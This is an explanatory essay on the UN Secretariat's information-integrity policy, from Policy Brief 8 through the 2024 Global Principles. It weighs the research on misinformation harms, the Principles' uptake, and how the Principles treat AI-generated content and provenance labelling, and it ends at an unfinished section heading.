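# The UN Secretariat's case for information integrity, from Policy Brief 8 to the Global Principles

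## What harm did Policy Brief 8 describe, and what did it propose?

Information integrity is the United Nations' term for the soundness of the information people encounter, especially online. Since 2023 the UN has built a policy around it, aimed at false claims and hate speech on social media, search engines and messaging apps. Most of that policy is in two texts. In June 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres published Policy Brief 8, which proposed a voluntary code of conduct for governments, technology companies and advertisers. In June 2024 the UN Secretariat issued the United Nations Global Principles for Information Integrity, which replaced the brief's nine principles with five. Critics have called the project censorship, and researchers disagree about how much harm online falsehood does.

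The Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff, which works under the Secretary-General. It can study problems, call meetings and recommend action, but cannot bind member states. The brief grew out of Our Common Agenda, a 2021 report in which Guterres set out his plans for international cooperation and called for an "empirically backed consensus around facts, science and knowledge". Governments were to discuss these plans at a Summit of the Future in 2024. To prepare for it, Guterres issued eleven policy briefs between March and July 2023, which Elena Kosolapova summarised for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation. The eighth, the United Nations' *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023), is dated 28 April, and Guterres launched it in New York on 12 June.

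The UN's Policy Brief 8 defines information integrity as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information" and names three threats to it. Disinformation is false information that people spread to deceive and do harm. Misinformation is false information that people pass on in good faith. Hate speech, in the UN's working definition, is communication that attacks or demeans people because of their identity, such as their religion, ethnicity or gender.

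Guterres admits that governments have not agreed on any of these definitions. UN bodies do not fully agree either. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, applies the word disinformation to harmful false or misleading content whatever the motive, whereas the brief defines it by intent and concedes that intent is hard to establish in practice. Guterres says this lack of agreement "should not result in inertia". That is a fair reply if the aim is to fund research, but a weaker one for a code that asks companies to withdraw advertising from content covered by these unsettled terms. Hate speech also fits poorly under information integrity, because an insult may contain no factual claim at all, in which case inaccuracy cannot be what is wrong with it.

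### The argument

Policy Brief 8 grants that lies and hatred are old, but Guterres thinks their scale is new. His explanation starts with money. Most large platforms sell advertising, so they earn more the longer people stay. Their ranking systems favour posts that hold attention, and false or hateful posts that stir strong feeling often hold it best. The systems therefore give such posts extra reach, known as algorithmic amplification, and the platforms profit from it. Others profit too. Governments, politicians and companies hire public relations firms to plant false stories, sometimes on cloned copies of real news sites, and individuals use false claims to sell fake cures.

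Guterres concludes that some of the worst effects occur in places that platforms neglect even though many people there use them. Platforms spend most of their moderation effort in the global North. Elsewhere, they often outsource the work to people who have seconds to judge each post, or leave it to automated systems that make many errors in English and more in other languages. Countries at war get little moderation of either kind because they tend to be poor markets for advertising. Guterres's clearest example is Myanmar. In 2018, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council called Facebook the country's leading platform for hate speech.

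Policy Brief 8 also describes how governments make the problem worse. By the brief's count, states had adopted or considered at least 70 laws on digital platforms in four years. Many focus on removing content, and some are so broad that they silence speech protected by international law. Other governments shut down the internet or ban whole platforms. Some officials use the fight against falsehood as a pretext to target journalists and opponents. States and political leaders are also the source of some of the most potent disinformation.

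Guterres holds such measures to the rule in article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties when he wrote. A limit on expression must pass a three-part test, which the brief states as follows:

- Legality: a law must provide for the limit, and must separate lawful from unlawful expression with enough precision.
- Necessity and proportionality: the limit must demonstrably place the least possible burden on the right, and must actually protect, or be likely to protect, the interest at stake.
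- Legitimacy: that interest must be one that article 19(3) lists.

The list covers the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals, but not truth. Proof that a statement is false is therefore not enough for a state to restrict it. The state also needs evidence that the statement endangers one of the listed interests.

### What the brief's figures measure

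The UN brief's chapter on harm opens with a survey finding that 58.5 per cent of regular internet and social media users worry about encountering misinformation. The figure comes from *Who is afraid of fake news?* (Knuutila, Neudert and Howard, 2022), which used data from the 2019 World Risk Poll of 154,195 people in 142 countries. Interviewers asked only the 89,613 respondents who had used the internet in the previous 30 days whether they worried about "receiving false information" when online. The last interviews took place in January 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic had properly begun.

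The figure measures worry, which turns out to be a poor guide to how much false information there is. Knuutila and colleagues compared the answers with expert ratings of how much false information governments and parties spread in each country and found no statistically significant link. Concern ranged from 26.4 per cent in Lithuania to 87.4 per cent in Malawi, and was higher in liberal democracies than in closed autocracies. This doesn't make the survey a bad one, but Guterres cites it under a heading about what harm is being caused, which the survey did not measure.

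In early 2022 the UN Department of Peace Operations asked its peacekeepers how misinformation and disinformation affected them. In Policy Brief 8, Guterres reports that 70 per cent saw a "severe, critical or moderate" impact on their work and 75 per cent saw an impact on their safety. Albert Trithart's *Disinformation Is a Growing Threat for UN Peacekeepers* (Global Observatory, 2022) reports that 41 per cent called the impact on their work critical or severe, and 45 per cent said the same of their safety. The rest of the brief's totals, about 30 points in each case, are people who answered "moderate". When the department repeated the survey in 2025, the totals were nearly the same, at 68 and 76 per cent (Miyashita and Sundelin, *Weapons of war*).

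These are opinions, but they come from people on the spot describing harm to themselves, and concrete cases support them. In 2020 an online campaign in the Central African Republic falsely accused four UN staff members of trafficking weapons and called for violence against the mission. A UN official in Mali told Trithart's institute that some villagers had come to fear patrols, partly because of false claims that the mission was colluding with terrorists. But Trithart traces many of the rumours to frustration with years of insecurity under foreign intervention, and he points out that accusations of misconduct by peacekeepers sometimes have a basis.

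The third figure is the monthly number of Twitter posts using the hashtag #climatescam. It was below 2,700 until the middle of 2022, then reached 80,000 that July and 199,000 the following January. The UN's communications department counted the posts using data from the monitoring firm Talkwalker. The more than seventyfold rise is a large increase in volume, but the count does not separate believers from people mocking them, or a few busy accounts from many casual ones. It also does not show how many users saw the posts or changed their minds. Guterres claims in the same passage that climate falsehoods "are delaying urgently needed action". Experiments are better evidence for such a claim. *The gateway (mis)belief model*, a 2025 paper on climate attitudes, cites several in which exposure to climate misinformation made people perceive less scientific consensus, or made them less willing to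 sign a petition or cut their own emissions.

At the launch, Guterres cited a figure that is not in the brief. He told reporters that an MIT study had shown false information multiplying "six times more" than true information on one platform, according to the United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. The study, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), followed about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each carrying a claim that fact-checking organisations had rated. It found a difference in speed, with true stories taking about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. It also found that falsehoods were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, which is closer to what Guterres described but far less than six times.

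A more awkward problem for the brief's argument is that Vosoughi and colleagues attributed the gap between true and false news to people. The gap remained after they removed automated accounts. False stories were more novel, and people pass on novelty. The study did not test whether Twitter's ranking system favoured falsehood. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) later found that true and false news probably spread by much the same mechanism, with false news simply more infectious. Guterres used the six-fold figure to criticise a business model, but the research mainly documents a habit of users, which that business model may or may not make worse.

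### How much harm does misinformation do?

Guterres wrote that the danger "cannot be overstated", but a number of social scientists think people regularly overstate it. A year after the brief, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the behavioural research and found that most people see little false or extremist content, while a small fringe seeks it out and sees a lot. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy sites drew 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites, and 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to links from dubious sites. On this view, large raw counts mislead because they are given without a total for comparison, as the #climatescam figure is.

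Budak and colleagues also dispute the role of algorithms, which the brief puts at the start of its causal account. In the most comprehensive study they know of, researchers switched a large sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from a ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The ranked feed had shown people more content from politically like-minded sources but less from untrustworthy ones, and the switch had no measurable effect on a range of political attitudes. On YouTube, 0.4 per cent of algorithmic recommendations led to extremist channels. They acknowledge that these findings don't prove amplification never happens, and three months is a short time. Still, the better-designed studies count against the claim that engagement ranking is the main reason people encounter falsehoods.

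The same review, however, supports Guterres on the neglected markets. Nearly all the reassuring data come from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist content in their feeds, partly because platforms do less about it there. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours working on false or misleading content, but only 13 per cent of that time went to content outside the United States. It offered its service in 110 languages and had reviewers for 70. This is the best-supported part of the brief's argument, though the evidence shows neglect and only makes greater harm likely. Hardly anyone has measured the harm, and the brief also criticizes the lack of data for researchers.

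Other researchers reject the sceptical reading. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, argue that misinformation is far from negligible "if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied", and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours. The definition matters because accurate reporting can also mislead. A panel of psychologists, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, give the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but there was no evidence for the cause it implied. By one estimate, the story did far more damage to attitudes towards vaccination than the misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged. Policy Brief 8 would not count it as misinformation,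 because it defines misinformation as inaccurate information. A broader definition would capture more of the harm, but it would also bring more ordinary journalism under suspicion.

The panel's report, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, is the most useful guide to the size of the effects. Two of the panel's members had also signed the Ecker paper, so the report is unlikely to lean towards the sceptics. Van der Linden and colleagues found that misinformation has large effects on what people believe, considerably smaller ones on their attitudes, and small ones on what they intend to do. Few studies measure what people actually do. One study of 166 countries found that a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a two-percentage-point fall in vaccination. Another found that media coverage of the false link between the measles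 vaccine and autism reduced childhood immunisation in Italy, though the study was not about social platforms in particular.

By 2026 the debate had shifted from whether misinformation matters to what kind of cause it is. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that nobody should ignore it. They accept that it shapes specific mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but think mistrust and polarisation come first and explain both why people welcome the false claim and why they refuse the vaccine. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that the influence runs in both directions. According to an earlier article, *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, distrust may make people receptive to falsehoods, which may then deepen the distrust. Misinformation counts as a cause if an otherwise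 identical world without it would turn out differently.

Much of the brief does not meet that test. In its starkest sentence on health, it states that many victims of COVID-19 refused vaccination or basic precautions "after being exposed" to false claims online. Some of those people might have refused even without that exposure. Guterres seems partly drawn to the other view, since he writes later that falsehood and hate spread when people feel excluded and unheard. If Altay and Mercier are right, reducing false claims online would do little for vaccination while the mistrust remained. It would have some effect if Tay and colleagues are right, though the panel's findings suggest that the average effect would be modest.

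*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes three framings of the subject: first alarm, then the claim that effects are "limited or zero", and now the position that particular falsehoods do harm in particular circumstances. The peacekeepers' reports fit the third framing. So does some of the evidence on hate speech, which is in places firmer than the evidence on misinformation. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) cites work by Müller and Schwarz showing that anti-immigrant hate crimes fell when outside events reduced social media use. The sweeping claim that online lies pose an "existential risk to humanity" has no comparable support. It may also do harm, because the UK paper cites research in which alarmist talk about misinformation lowered confidence in democracy and raised support for restrictions on speech.

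### The proposed code

Policy Brief 8 bases the code on nine principles. Those who joined would commit to information integrity, respect human rights and support independent media. They would also be more open about how they work, give users more power, and make research and access to data easier. The last three principles are larger-scale responses, stronger disincentives against falsehood and hate, and better trust and safety on the platforms.

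In its most ambitious proposal, Policy Brief 8 asks platforms to "move away from business models that prioritize engagement above human rights, privacy and safety", which for most of them would mean changing how they make money. More narrowly, it asks both platforms and advertisers to keep advertisements away from misinformation, disinformation and hate speech, and not to promote advertisements that contain disinformation. Guterres takes the argument for this demonetisation from campaigners, who observe that people have a human right to express themselves but not to profit from it. He had a model in the European Union's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation, whose signatories had already made similar promises.

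Policy Brief 8 also proposes that platforms apply their policies consistently across countries, pay for moderation in every language they operate in, and open their data to researchers while protecting users' privacy. These proposals follow from the stronger half of its argument, and Budak and colleagues ask for much the same, despite their doubts about the harm. The brief's demand that platforms abandon engagement-driven business models depends on the disputed claim about algorithms.

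States would also have duties to protect journalists, guarantee plural media, and prevent anyone from misusing action against falsehood to block legitimate opinion, whether by shutting down the internet or by banning platforms and media outlets. Everyone who joined, governments included, would refrain from using, supporting or amplifying disinformation and hate speech for any purpose. The last recommendation, on the safe use of artificial intelligence, reflects a short passage about chatbots and deepfakes.

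At the launch, Guterres described one proposal in stronger terms than the brief does. He spoke of agreed protocols for a rapid response "by Governments and digital platforms" in times of conflict and high social tension. The closest passage in the brief calls on platforms alone to respond faster to reports about content, especially in conflict settings. The press release, the United Nations' *Launch of Policy Brief on Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023), does not include the protocols in its list of proposals. The difference matters because the brief discusses at length governments that pressure platforms.

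For enforcement, Policy Brief 8 suggests that follow-up "could include" an independent observatory of recognised experts, who would assess what the parties to the code had done. The observatory would have no authority over companies or governments that declined to sign, and the brief mentions no penalty for signatories that did nothing. Guterres made a firmer commitment about the Secretariat's own work, saying he would set up a dedicated staff to monitor falsehood and hate speech that affected UN operations and priorities, and to plan communications in response.

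The code was to be voluntary. According to the UN transcript of the launch, Guterres said it was "not something to be approved by the General Assembly". He would consult governments, platforms, scientists and civil society, then issue it under his own authority before the Summit of the Future. This avoided a negotiation among states that cannot agree on what disinformation is, and it meant that no state would have voted for the code. When a reporter asked who would judge what was true, Guterres said that platforms, governments, users, advertisers and civil society would share that job.

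Heidi Beirich, co-founder of the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, thought the proposed voluntary code was too weak. In the Associated Press report by Lederer (2023), *UN chief calls for coordinated global action on disinformation*, she said that voluntary codes had already failed to restrain the companies and that the remedy was legislation, which the UN cannot pass. When a journalist asked Guterres how confident he was that companies and governments would take concrete steps, he replied that he asked himself the same question.

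## What do the five Global Principles ask, and do they bind anyone?

Guterres had promised to consult widely before issuing the code, and at the end of 2023 the people he consulted still thought they were discussing a code. The United Nations' *Online Consultation Form for the UN Code of Conduct* invited comments of up to 200 words on each of the nine principles in Policy Brief 8. The Integrity Institute, a professional association for people who work on platform safety, sent its comments in December 2023. In *United Nations Code of Conduct for Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023), from the same month, the think tank GLOBSEC expected the UN to invite governments to implement the code nationally.

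On 29 April 2024, Melissa Fleming told the Committee on Information that the code "is now framed as" the Global Principles. Fleming heads the Department of Global Communications, the Secretariat department that ran the consultations, and member states guide its work through the committee. Her *Opening Statement to the 46th session of the Committee on Information* (Fleming, 2024) gave no reason for the new name. *The End of Infodemic?*, Häkkinen and Saari's history of the process based on UN documents, does not cite an official reason either.

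Fleming reported how governments had reacted at an informal meeting two weeks earlier. They liked the involvement of companies and civil society, the attention to AI and the offer of help with national capacity, but a code could have included all of these too. The most likely reason for choosing principles is that, unlike a code, they don't need signatories or anyone to check that signatories comply. This is a guess, but it fits what the Secretariat removed.

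### What changed between the two texts

Policy Brief 8 defined information integrity mainly by accuracy. The Global Principles, which Guterres launched on 24 June 2024, instead describe it as "a pluralistic information space" that upholds human rights, peaceful societies and a sustainable future (United Nations, 2024). Bot Populi's *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity*, an essay otherwise critical of the Principles, welcomes this change. It argues that the old definition focused attention on single pieces of information rather than on the businesses and institutions that produce and spread them, and that it gave governments an excuse to control what people may publish.

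The second point is the stronger one. If integrity means accuracy, somebody has to decide what is accurate, a problem a reporter raised with Guterres in 2023. But the new definition is so broad that it is hard to say when a country falls short of it. The Secretariat also stopped defining disinformation, misinformation and hate speech, though it still uses all three terms. It often writes instead of "risks to the integrity of the information ecosystem", and asks businesses not to spread such risks wilfully. A company that wanted to comply would struggle to work out what to stop doing. The United Nations' *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a later guide by Fleming's staff, mentions accuracy again, describing an ecosystem in which "reliable and accurate information is available to all".

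Most of the brief's nine principles appear in some form among the five. Transparency and research became a single principle, for instance, and "stronger disincentives" became "healthy incentives". Respect for human rights lost its separate heading, which disappointed Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that took part in the consultation. The organisation accepts in *The UN Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024) that rights still appear throughout the document, but finds them less prominent.

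Policy Brief 8 objected to "blanket" internet shutdowns. The Global Principles ask states to refrain from shutdowns of any form and from deliberately slowing connections. But they drop the brief's explicit objection to bans on platforms and media outlets, so only the general rule on limits to expression covers such bans.

The Secretariat also dropped the independent observatory. It instead asks companies to commission regular outside audits of their effects on human rights and to publish the results. An auditor hired by the company is a weaker check than an independent panel of experts, although outsiders would still learn more from published audits than most of them know now.

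### The five principles

Under *societal trust and resilience*, trust means people's confidence in the information they receive, including official information, and resilience means a society's ability to cope with manipulation. The Secretariat reasons that people cope better when they have varied sources and feel included, economically secure and politically empowered. This comes close to Altay and Mercier's view that misinformation is a symptom of mistrust. The Secretariat asks platforms to staff their safety teams in proportion to risk and to set up early-warning procedures for places in crisis or conflict. It asks governments to release public information promptly, in languages and formats that people can use. These measures would do little to make people more secure or less excluded. More trust is also not always better, since people are right to distrust officials who lie to them. The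 Secretariat partly allows for this by asking governments to earn trust through ethical communication.

*Healthy incentives* is about advertising. The Secretariat argues that technology companies have made buying online advertisements so complex and opaque that brands can pay for disinformation without knowing it. It wants advertisers to insist on detailed records of where their advertisements appeared. It also wants platforms to keep searchable libraries showing who bought each advertisement, what it cost and whom it targeted. These demands don't depend on the disputed claim about algorithms, because brands have good reason to want to know where their money goes.

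The larger demand under this principle has weakened. Policy Brief 8 told platforms to "move away" from business models that put engagement first. The Secretariat now asks them to "scope" models that do not rely on targeted, automated advertising, and it concedes that they are unlikely to give up their current ones readily. Bot Populi complains that this leaves reform to the companies and does not call on governments to regulate their incentives. The complaint is mostly fair. The Secretariat does write that states must protect people from abuses by business, through legislation if necessary, but it never applies this to advertising.

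The case for *public empowerment* is that people have little control over their personal data or the systems that choose what they see. The principle asks platforms to offer simple controls and a working complaints process. It also asks them to make their services interoperable, so that users could combine them with services from other providers, such as a different recommendation system. Bot Populi doubts that this would help, because many users never change their default settings and those who do might pick feeds that echo their own opinions. The second worry matters less if the first is right, since few people would then choose such feeds. The first is more serious, and it suggests that the quality of the default matters more than the number of alternatives.

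On *independent, free and pluralistic media*, the Secretariat starts from the loss of advertising revenue to large technology companies, which has especially weakened local journalism. It asks states to protect journalists from violence and harassment. It asks news organisations to disclose their owners and funders, and to provide information free of charge in emergencies, which is a lot to ask of outlets that are short of money. Bot Populi finds little here for the press beyond the protection of journalists, but it overlooks some requests, including those for development aid to public interest media and for companies to advertise with such outlets. The Secretariat attaches no sums or targets to any of these requests, however.

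*Transparency and research* has the strongest support because it addresses the shortage of evidence that troubles both sides of the dispute over harm. A handful of companies hold most of the relevant data, and the few countries where most of them are based make rules that affect everyone else. The Secretariat asks platforms to give researchers machine-readable data, at minimal cost, on how their ranking systems work, which accounts they have removed or demoted, and what they spend on safety in each language. Global Partners Digital had asked for a wider definition of researchers, and the final text includes journalists and civil society groups. But Meta had recently closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track misinformation on Facebook and Instagram, as Bot Populi notes.

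The Secretariat turns these principles into 70 recommendations for seven groups.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 22 | Publish governments' requests to remove or place content |
| AI actors | 6 | Let independent researchers audit AI models |
| Advertisers and other businesses | 8 | Vet outlets before advertising with them |
| News media | 6 | Separate news from opinion and sponsored content |
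| Researchers, civil society and fact-checkers | 6 | Disclose fact-checkers' sources of funding |
| States and political actors | 15 | Do not run or sponsor disinformation campaigns |
| The United Nations | 7 | Set up a central unit on information integrity |

Nearly a third of the recommendations are for technology companies, over which the UN has no authority.

### What is binding

The Global Principles do not themselves oblige anyone to do any of this. The Secretariat consulted governments, but they did not negotiate the text or vote on it. There is no list of signatories that must comply, no monitoring body and no penalty. Global Partners Digital feared that without follow-up the result would be a "well-meaning but ultimately toothless text", added to many earlier voluntary UN frameworks.

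Some of the duties do bind states, because states accepted them elsewhere. Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must already apply the three-part test to any limit on expression. The Covenant also requires them to prohibit both propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Secretariat repeats these rules, reminding governments of their duty to restrict some speech as well as protect the rest. It also tells them to carry out Security Council resolutions on protecting peace operations from false information, though how far those bind states depends on the resolution.

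Other requests to states go beyond existing law. Under the Covenant, a government could try to justify a shutdown as necessary and proportionate, but the Secretariat asks governments not to impose any. Its requests that states teach media literacy, fund independent research and aid public interest media are also recommendations.

Everything in the document is voluntary for companies. The Secretariat relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty either. Companies face enforceable rules where lawmakers have passed them, as the European Union did with its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and requires them to be more open. The Principles come closest to binding the UN itself. The Secretariat writes that they "apply to the United Nations and its international civil servants", but it names nobody to check compliance.

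The Principles are voluntary, and Guterres presented them as no more than "a starting point for solutions", according to the United Nations' *Highlights of the U.N. System* (2024). Their importance therefore depends on whether governments have since written them into their own agreements or companies have changed what they do.

### Who has taken them up?

Governments came closest to adopting the idea at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, where they agreed the Pact for the Future. The Pact includes the Global Digital Compact, which contains commitments on information integrity. Häkkinen and Saari report that states undertook to teach digital and media literacy and to spread independent, fact-based information. States negotiated both documents, so both carry political weight that the Principles lack, though neither is a treaty. These commitments are among the easiest to accept, because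 a government can teach schoolchildren to check their sources without giving up its own propaganda. Häkkinen and Saari doubt that the major powers, which compete for influence through information, are committed to the Principles at all.

The most practical work has been on climate change. In November 2024, Brazil, the UN and UNESCO launched the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The initiative has a fund for research and campaigns, and it aimed to bring information integrity into the UN's annual climate conferences. *From Principles to Practice*, by Fleming's staff, records that information integrity had entered the conference's Action Agenda for the first time by September 2025. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, that November, a group of governments endorsed a declaration on climate information, which commits only those that chose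 to join.

In July 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted an updated resolution on disinformation. Ukraine drafted it with Britain, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, according to the news outlet 24 Канал, in *Україна оновила резолюцію ООН про боротьбу з дезінформацією* (2026). It covers AI and synthetic content, protection for people harmed by disinformation, and stronger information integrity. It also repeats that governments may not use fighting disinformation as a pretext for limiting expression. The resolution shows that the Secretariat's vocabulary has spread, but it is weak evidence that the Principles had any effect, because Ukraine began this campaign in 2022, two years before they existed.

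British support has been similar. On 3 November 2026 Ed Thicknesse, a British diplomat, addressed the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, which deals with UN information work. In *The UK is deeply concerned by the growing threats to information integrity*, Thicknesse (2026) thanked Fleming's department for its "impactful work" and said that Britain pays for projects to help peacekeepers deal with false information. Most of his speech was about Russian disinformation, the safety of peacekeepers and attacks on journalists, and he did not mention the Global Principles. A government can support the UN's work on these issues while ignoring the 15 recommendations addressed to states and politicians.

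Brazil, the Secretariat, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme held an Information Integrity Solutions Dialogue in New York during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. Global Issues' *Collective action needed to tackle global information crisis, UN-led dialogue hears* (2026), a reprinted UN News report, describes climate projects that participants hoped to copy in elections and disaster response. Speakers also mentioned work with advertisers to stop them funding harmful content by accident. The main new plan, which the UN was still developing, was a Global Information Integrity Exchange through which researchers and officials would share tools and training materials. The Exchange sounds much like the online resource hub that the Secretariat promised in the Global Principles more than two years earlier.

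These UN accounts mention no large technology company or advertiser that has committed to the Principles. The Forum on Information and Democracy offered to help put them into practice as soon as they came out, but it had already been sending the Secretariat similar recommendations. At the dialogue, Fleming said the priorities of the companies that dominate online information "remain the same: engagement, profit". If she is right, two years of the Principles had not changed the priorities of technology companies, the group with the most recommendations to follow.

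### Staff, money and the next Secretary-General

The Secretariat at least began to keep its promise about staff. Guterres announced a dedicated capacity in 2023, and Fleming told governments in April 2024 that her department was setting up a unit. By September 2025 an information integrity team was publishing guidance under its own name. The team recommends that organisations research a false claim, grade its risk and then choose a response. For example, a low-credibility post that stays on one platform needs only routine monitoring, while a coordinated campaign that incites violence and spreads quickly across platforms and languages needs an urgent, senior response.

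The team does not give its staff numbers or cost in its guide, and it works in an organisation that is short of money. Fleming opened the Committee on Information's 2025 session by describing how her department shapes a healthy "information ecosystem". According to a note on the United Nations' *Department of Global Communications Shapes Healthy, Reliable ‘Information Ecosystem’, Says Under-Secretary-General*, the UN could not afford its usual coverage of that meeting, and the summary is a translation from its French-language team. At the 2026 session, delegates again raised budget constraints, and the Philippines asked member states to give the department political and material support, according to the United Nations' *UN’s Reach Hinges on Communicating across Languages, Cultures, Speakers Stress*.

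Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that, at the start of that month, the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor, and that cuts in American funding had badly affected the UN. Because Guterres issued the Principles on his own authority, his successor could quietly drop them. The Global Digital Compact and the Human Rights Council resolution are safer because states adopted them. The department's work on the subject is also safer, though to a lesser degree. The European Union's representative said in 2026 that the Committee on Information's latest report, adopted by consensus, gives the department strong guidance to uphold information integrity, but that guidance does not guarantee the team a budget.

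## How do the Global Principles treat AI-generated content?

The 2023 United Nations brief treated artificial intelligence almost as an afterthought. It gave two paragraphs to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Guterres noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users about two months after launch, and warned that image generators and deepfakes could threaten information integrity. He wanted companies not to repeat the history of social media, which spread around the world before anyone had properly assessed the harm it might do. Only one of the brief's recommendations was about AI in general. It asked everyone to take "urgent and immediate measures" to use AI safely and ethically, but didn't specify any. Another asked platforms to invest in both human and AI moderation.

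The Global Principles, published a year later, address AI actors as one of seven groups. The term covers anyone, public or private, involved in at least one stage of an AI system's life cycle, so it includes a ministry that runs a chatbot as well as the company that trained it. The main concern in the text is that generative AI can create risks "at scale and with minimal costs", with results that are believable, emotionally resonant and hard to detect. Convincing fakes have become cheap to make, but they also need an audience. Much of the extra supply may go to the small fringe that, as Budak and colleagues found, already seeks out false content.

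### What the Secretariat asks for

The Global Principles' most prominent request on AI-generated content is that technology companies and news media clearly label AI-generated or AI-mediated content, both visibly and in the metadata (the descriptive information stored with a file). The Principles also ask platforms to show when advertisements, including political ones, use AI, and ask news outlets to label AI-generated advertising.

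The Secretariat never defines "AI-mediated". The term could cover both a candidate's real speech after software has removed the background noise and a speech the candidate never gave. If a platform puts the same label on both, voters can't tell from the label whether the candidate said those words.

The Global Principles call on AI actors to develop ways to show provenance, such as watermarks and certificates of authenticity, and to work with others on standard labelling that is easy to use. They also call on AI actors to let users report provenance information that is wrong or misleading. These reports matter because a wrong label can discredit a genuine recording.

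The Secretariat also wants developers to assess their models' risks to human rights, explain publicly how new advances might harm the information ecosystem, and open their models to independent audits. Auditors would get a "legal and technical safe harbour", meaning a company would not sue researchers or block their accounts for testing its model within agreed rules. The results should be public, including data on discrimination and on hallucinations (invented statements that look factual).

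The Global Principles also ask developers to train AI on reliable sources for issues critical to public well-being, but leave open who decides what is reliable. Developers are also asked to pay fairly for intellectual property used in training, including journalism. These two requests conflict slightly, since having to pay for good reporting gives developers a reason to use more free material. States should fund research into AI's effects, teach people about AI, and help prevent an "AI divide" between countries.

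The Global Principles do not call for removing content because it is AI-generated. The Secretariat asks platforms to apply the same safety policies to human and AI-generated media. For content that breaks a platform's rules and undermines human rights, it suggests responses such as labelling, demonetisation and reduced amplification. Treating both kinds of media alike is the right approach, because a false recording does the same damage whether an impressionist or a computer produced it. YouTube's policy is similar. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, quotes its warning that it will remove synthetic media that violates its general rules, whether or not it is labelled.

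According to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches UN Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024), Fleming used the launch to urge AI creators to remove content that does not comply with the Principles. The Principles themselves make no such request, and a company would find it hard to carry out because they set no standard for judging a single piece of content.

### How the marks work, and a recording they would miss

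Suppose someone fakes a recording of a candidate admitting to taking bribes a week before an election. They use an open-weight voice model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, and which doesn't mark its output as AI-generated. They post the recording on one platform, and other users copy it to three more.

A visible label is the simplest safeguard. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) observes that current labelling systems often focus on the uploader, who may have to declare AI use by ticking a box or switching on a setting. Someone trying to deceive voters will not make that declaration.

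Metadata is harder to fake. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as a set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The camera or software that makes the file writes these statements, ties them cryptographically to the content and signs them with a digital certificate. Anyone can check the signature, and the check should fail if the content has changed since it was signed.

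The bribery recording has no such record, because the voice model never wrote one. Even if it had, a user could remove the record, or a platform could destroy it by re-encoding the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this kind of metadata "silent when absent". Many genuine recordings lack it too, so its absence doesn't prove that a recording is fake. C2PA is therefore better at confirming real material than at exposing fakes. A campaign that signs its candidate's speeches still can't use a signature to prove that a conversation never happened. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that a file's history is a separate matter from whether its content represents events truthfully. For example, a signed, unedited video may show a politician lying.

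A watermark is a signal inside the content, such as small changes to an image or sound that a matching detector can read. Google designed its SynthID watermark to survive cropping and compression, according to The Intercept (2026), so it is more likely than metadata to last through several uploads. But a detector generally reads only the marks it was built for. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that Google's Gemini chatbot recognised images from Google's own generator in all five tests, even without their visible watermarks, but did poorly on videos from OpenAI's Sora.

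Watermarks can also be forged. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes an attack that causes the detector to find a valid watermark belonging to a different piece of media. A candidate's supporters could in principle use this attack to make a genuine, embarrassing recording look synthetic.

The bribery recording has no watermark either. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the software and can leave the watermark out. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that tracing fakes to their makers fails when people run open-source tools locally or when content moves between platforms. The only method left is a classifier, a program trained to recognise synthetic media from its features. It needs no watermark, but it can only estimate, so it will sometimes flag real recordings and pass fake ones.

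Audio is a weak spot in any case. *AI Watermarking* (2026) finds that tagging of AI output is limited but growing, and most common for images. The marks mostly identify people who don't object to being identified, so they are poor protection against a determined forger. They are still worth having, since a great deal of AI content is harmless and viewers may want to know what it is.

### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

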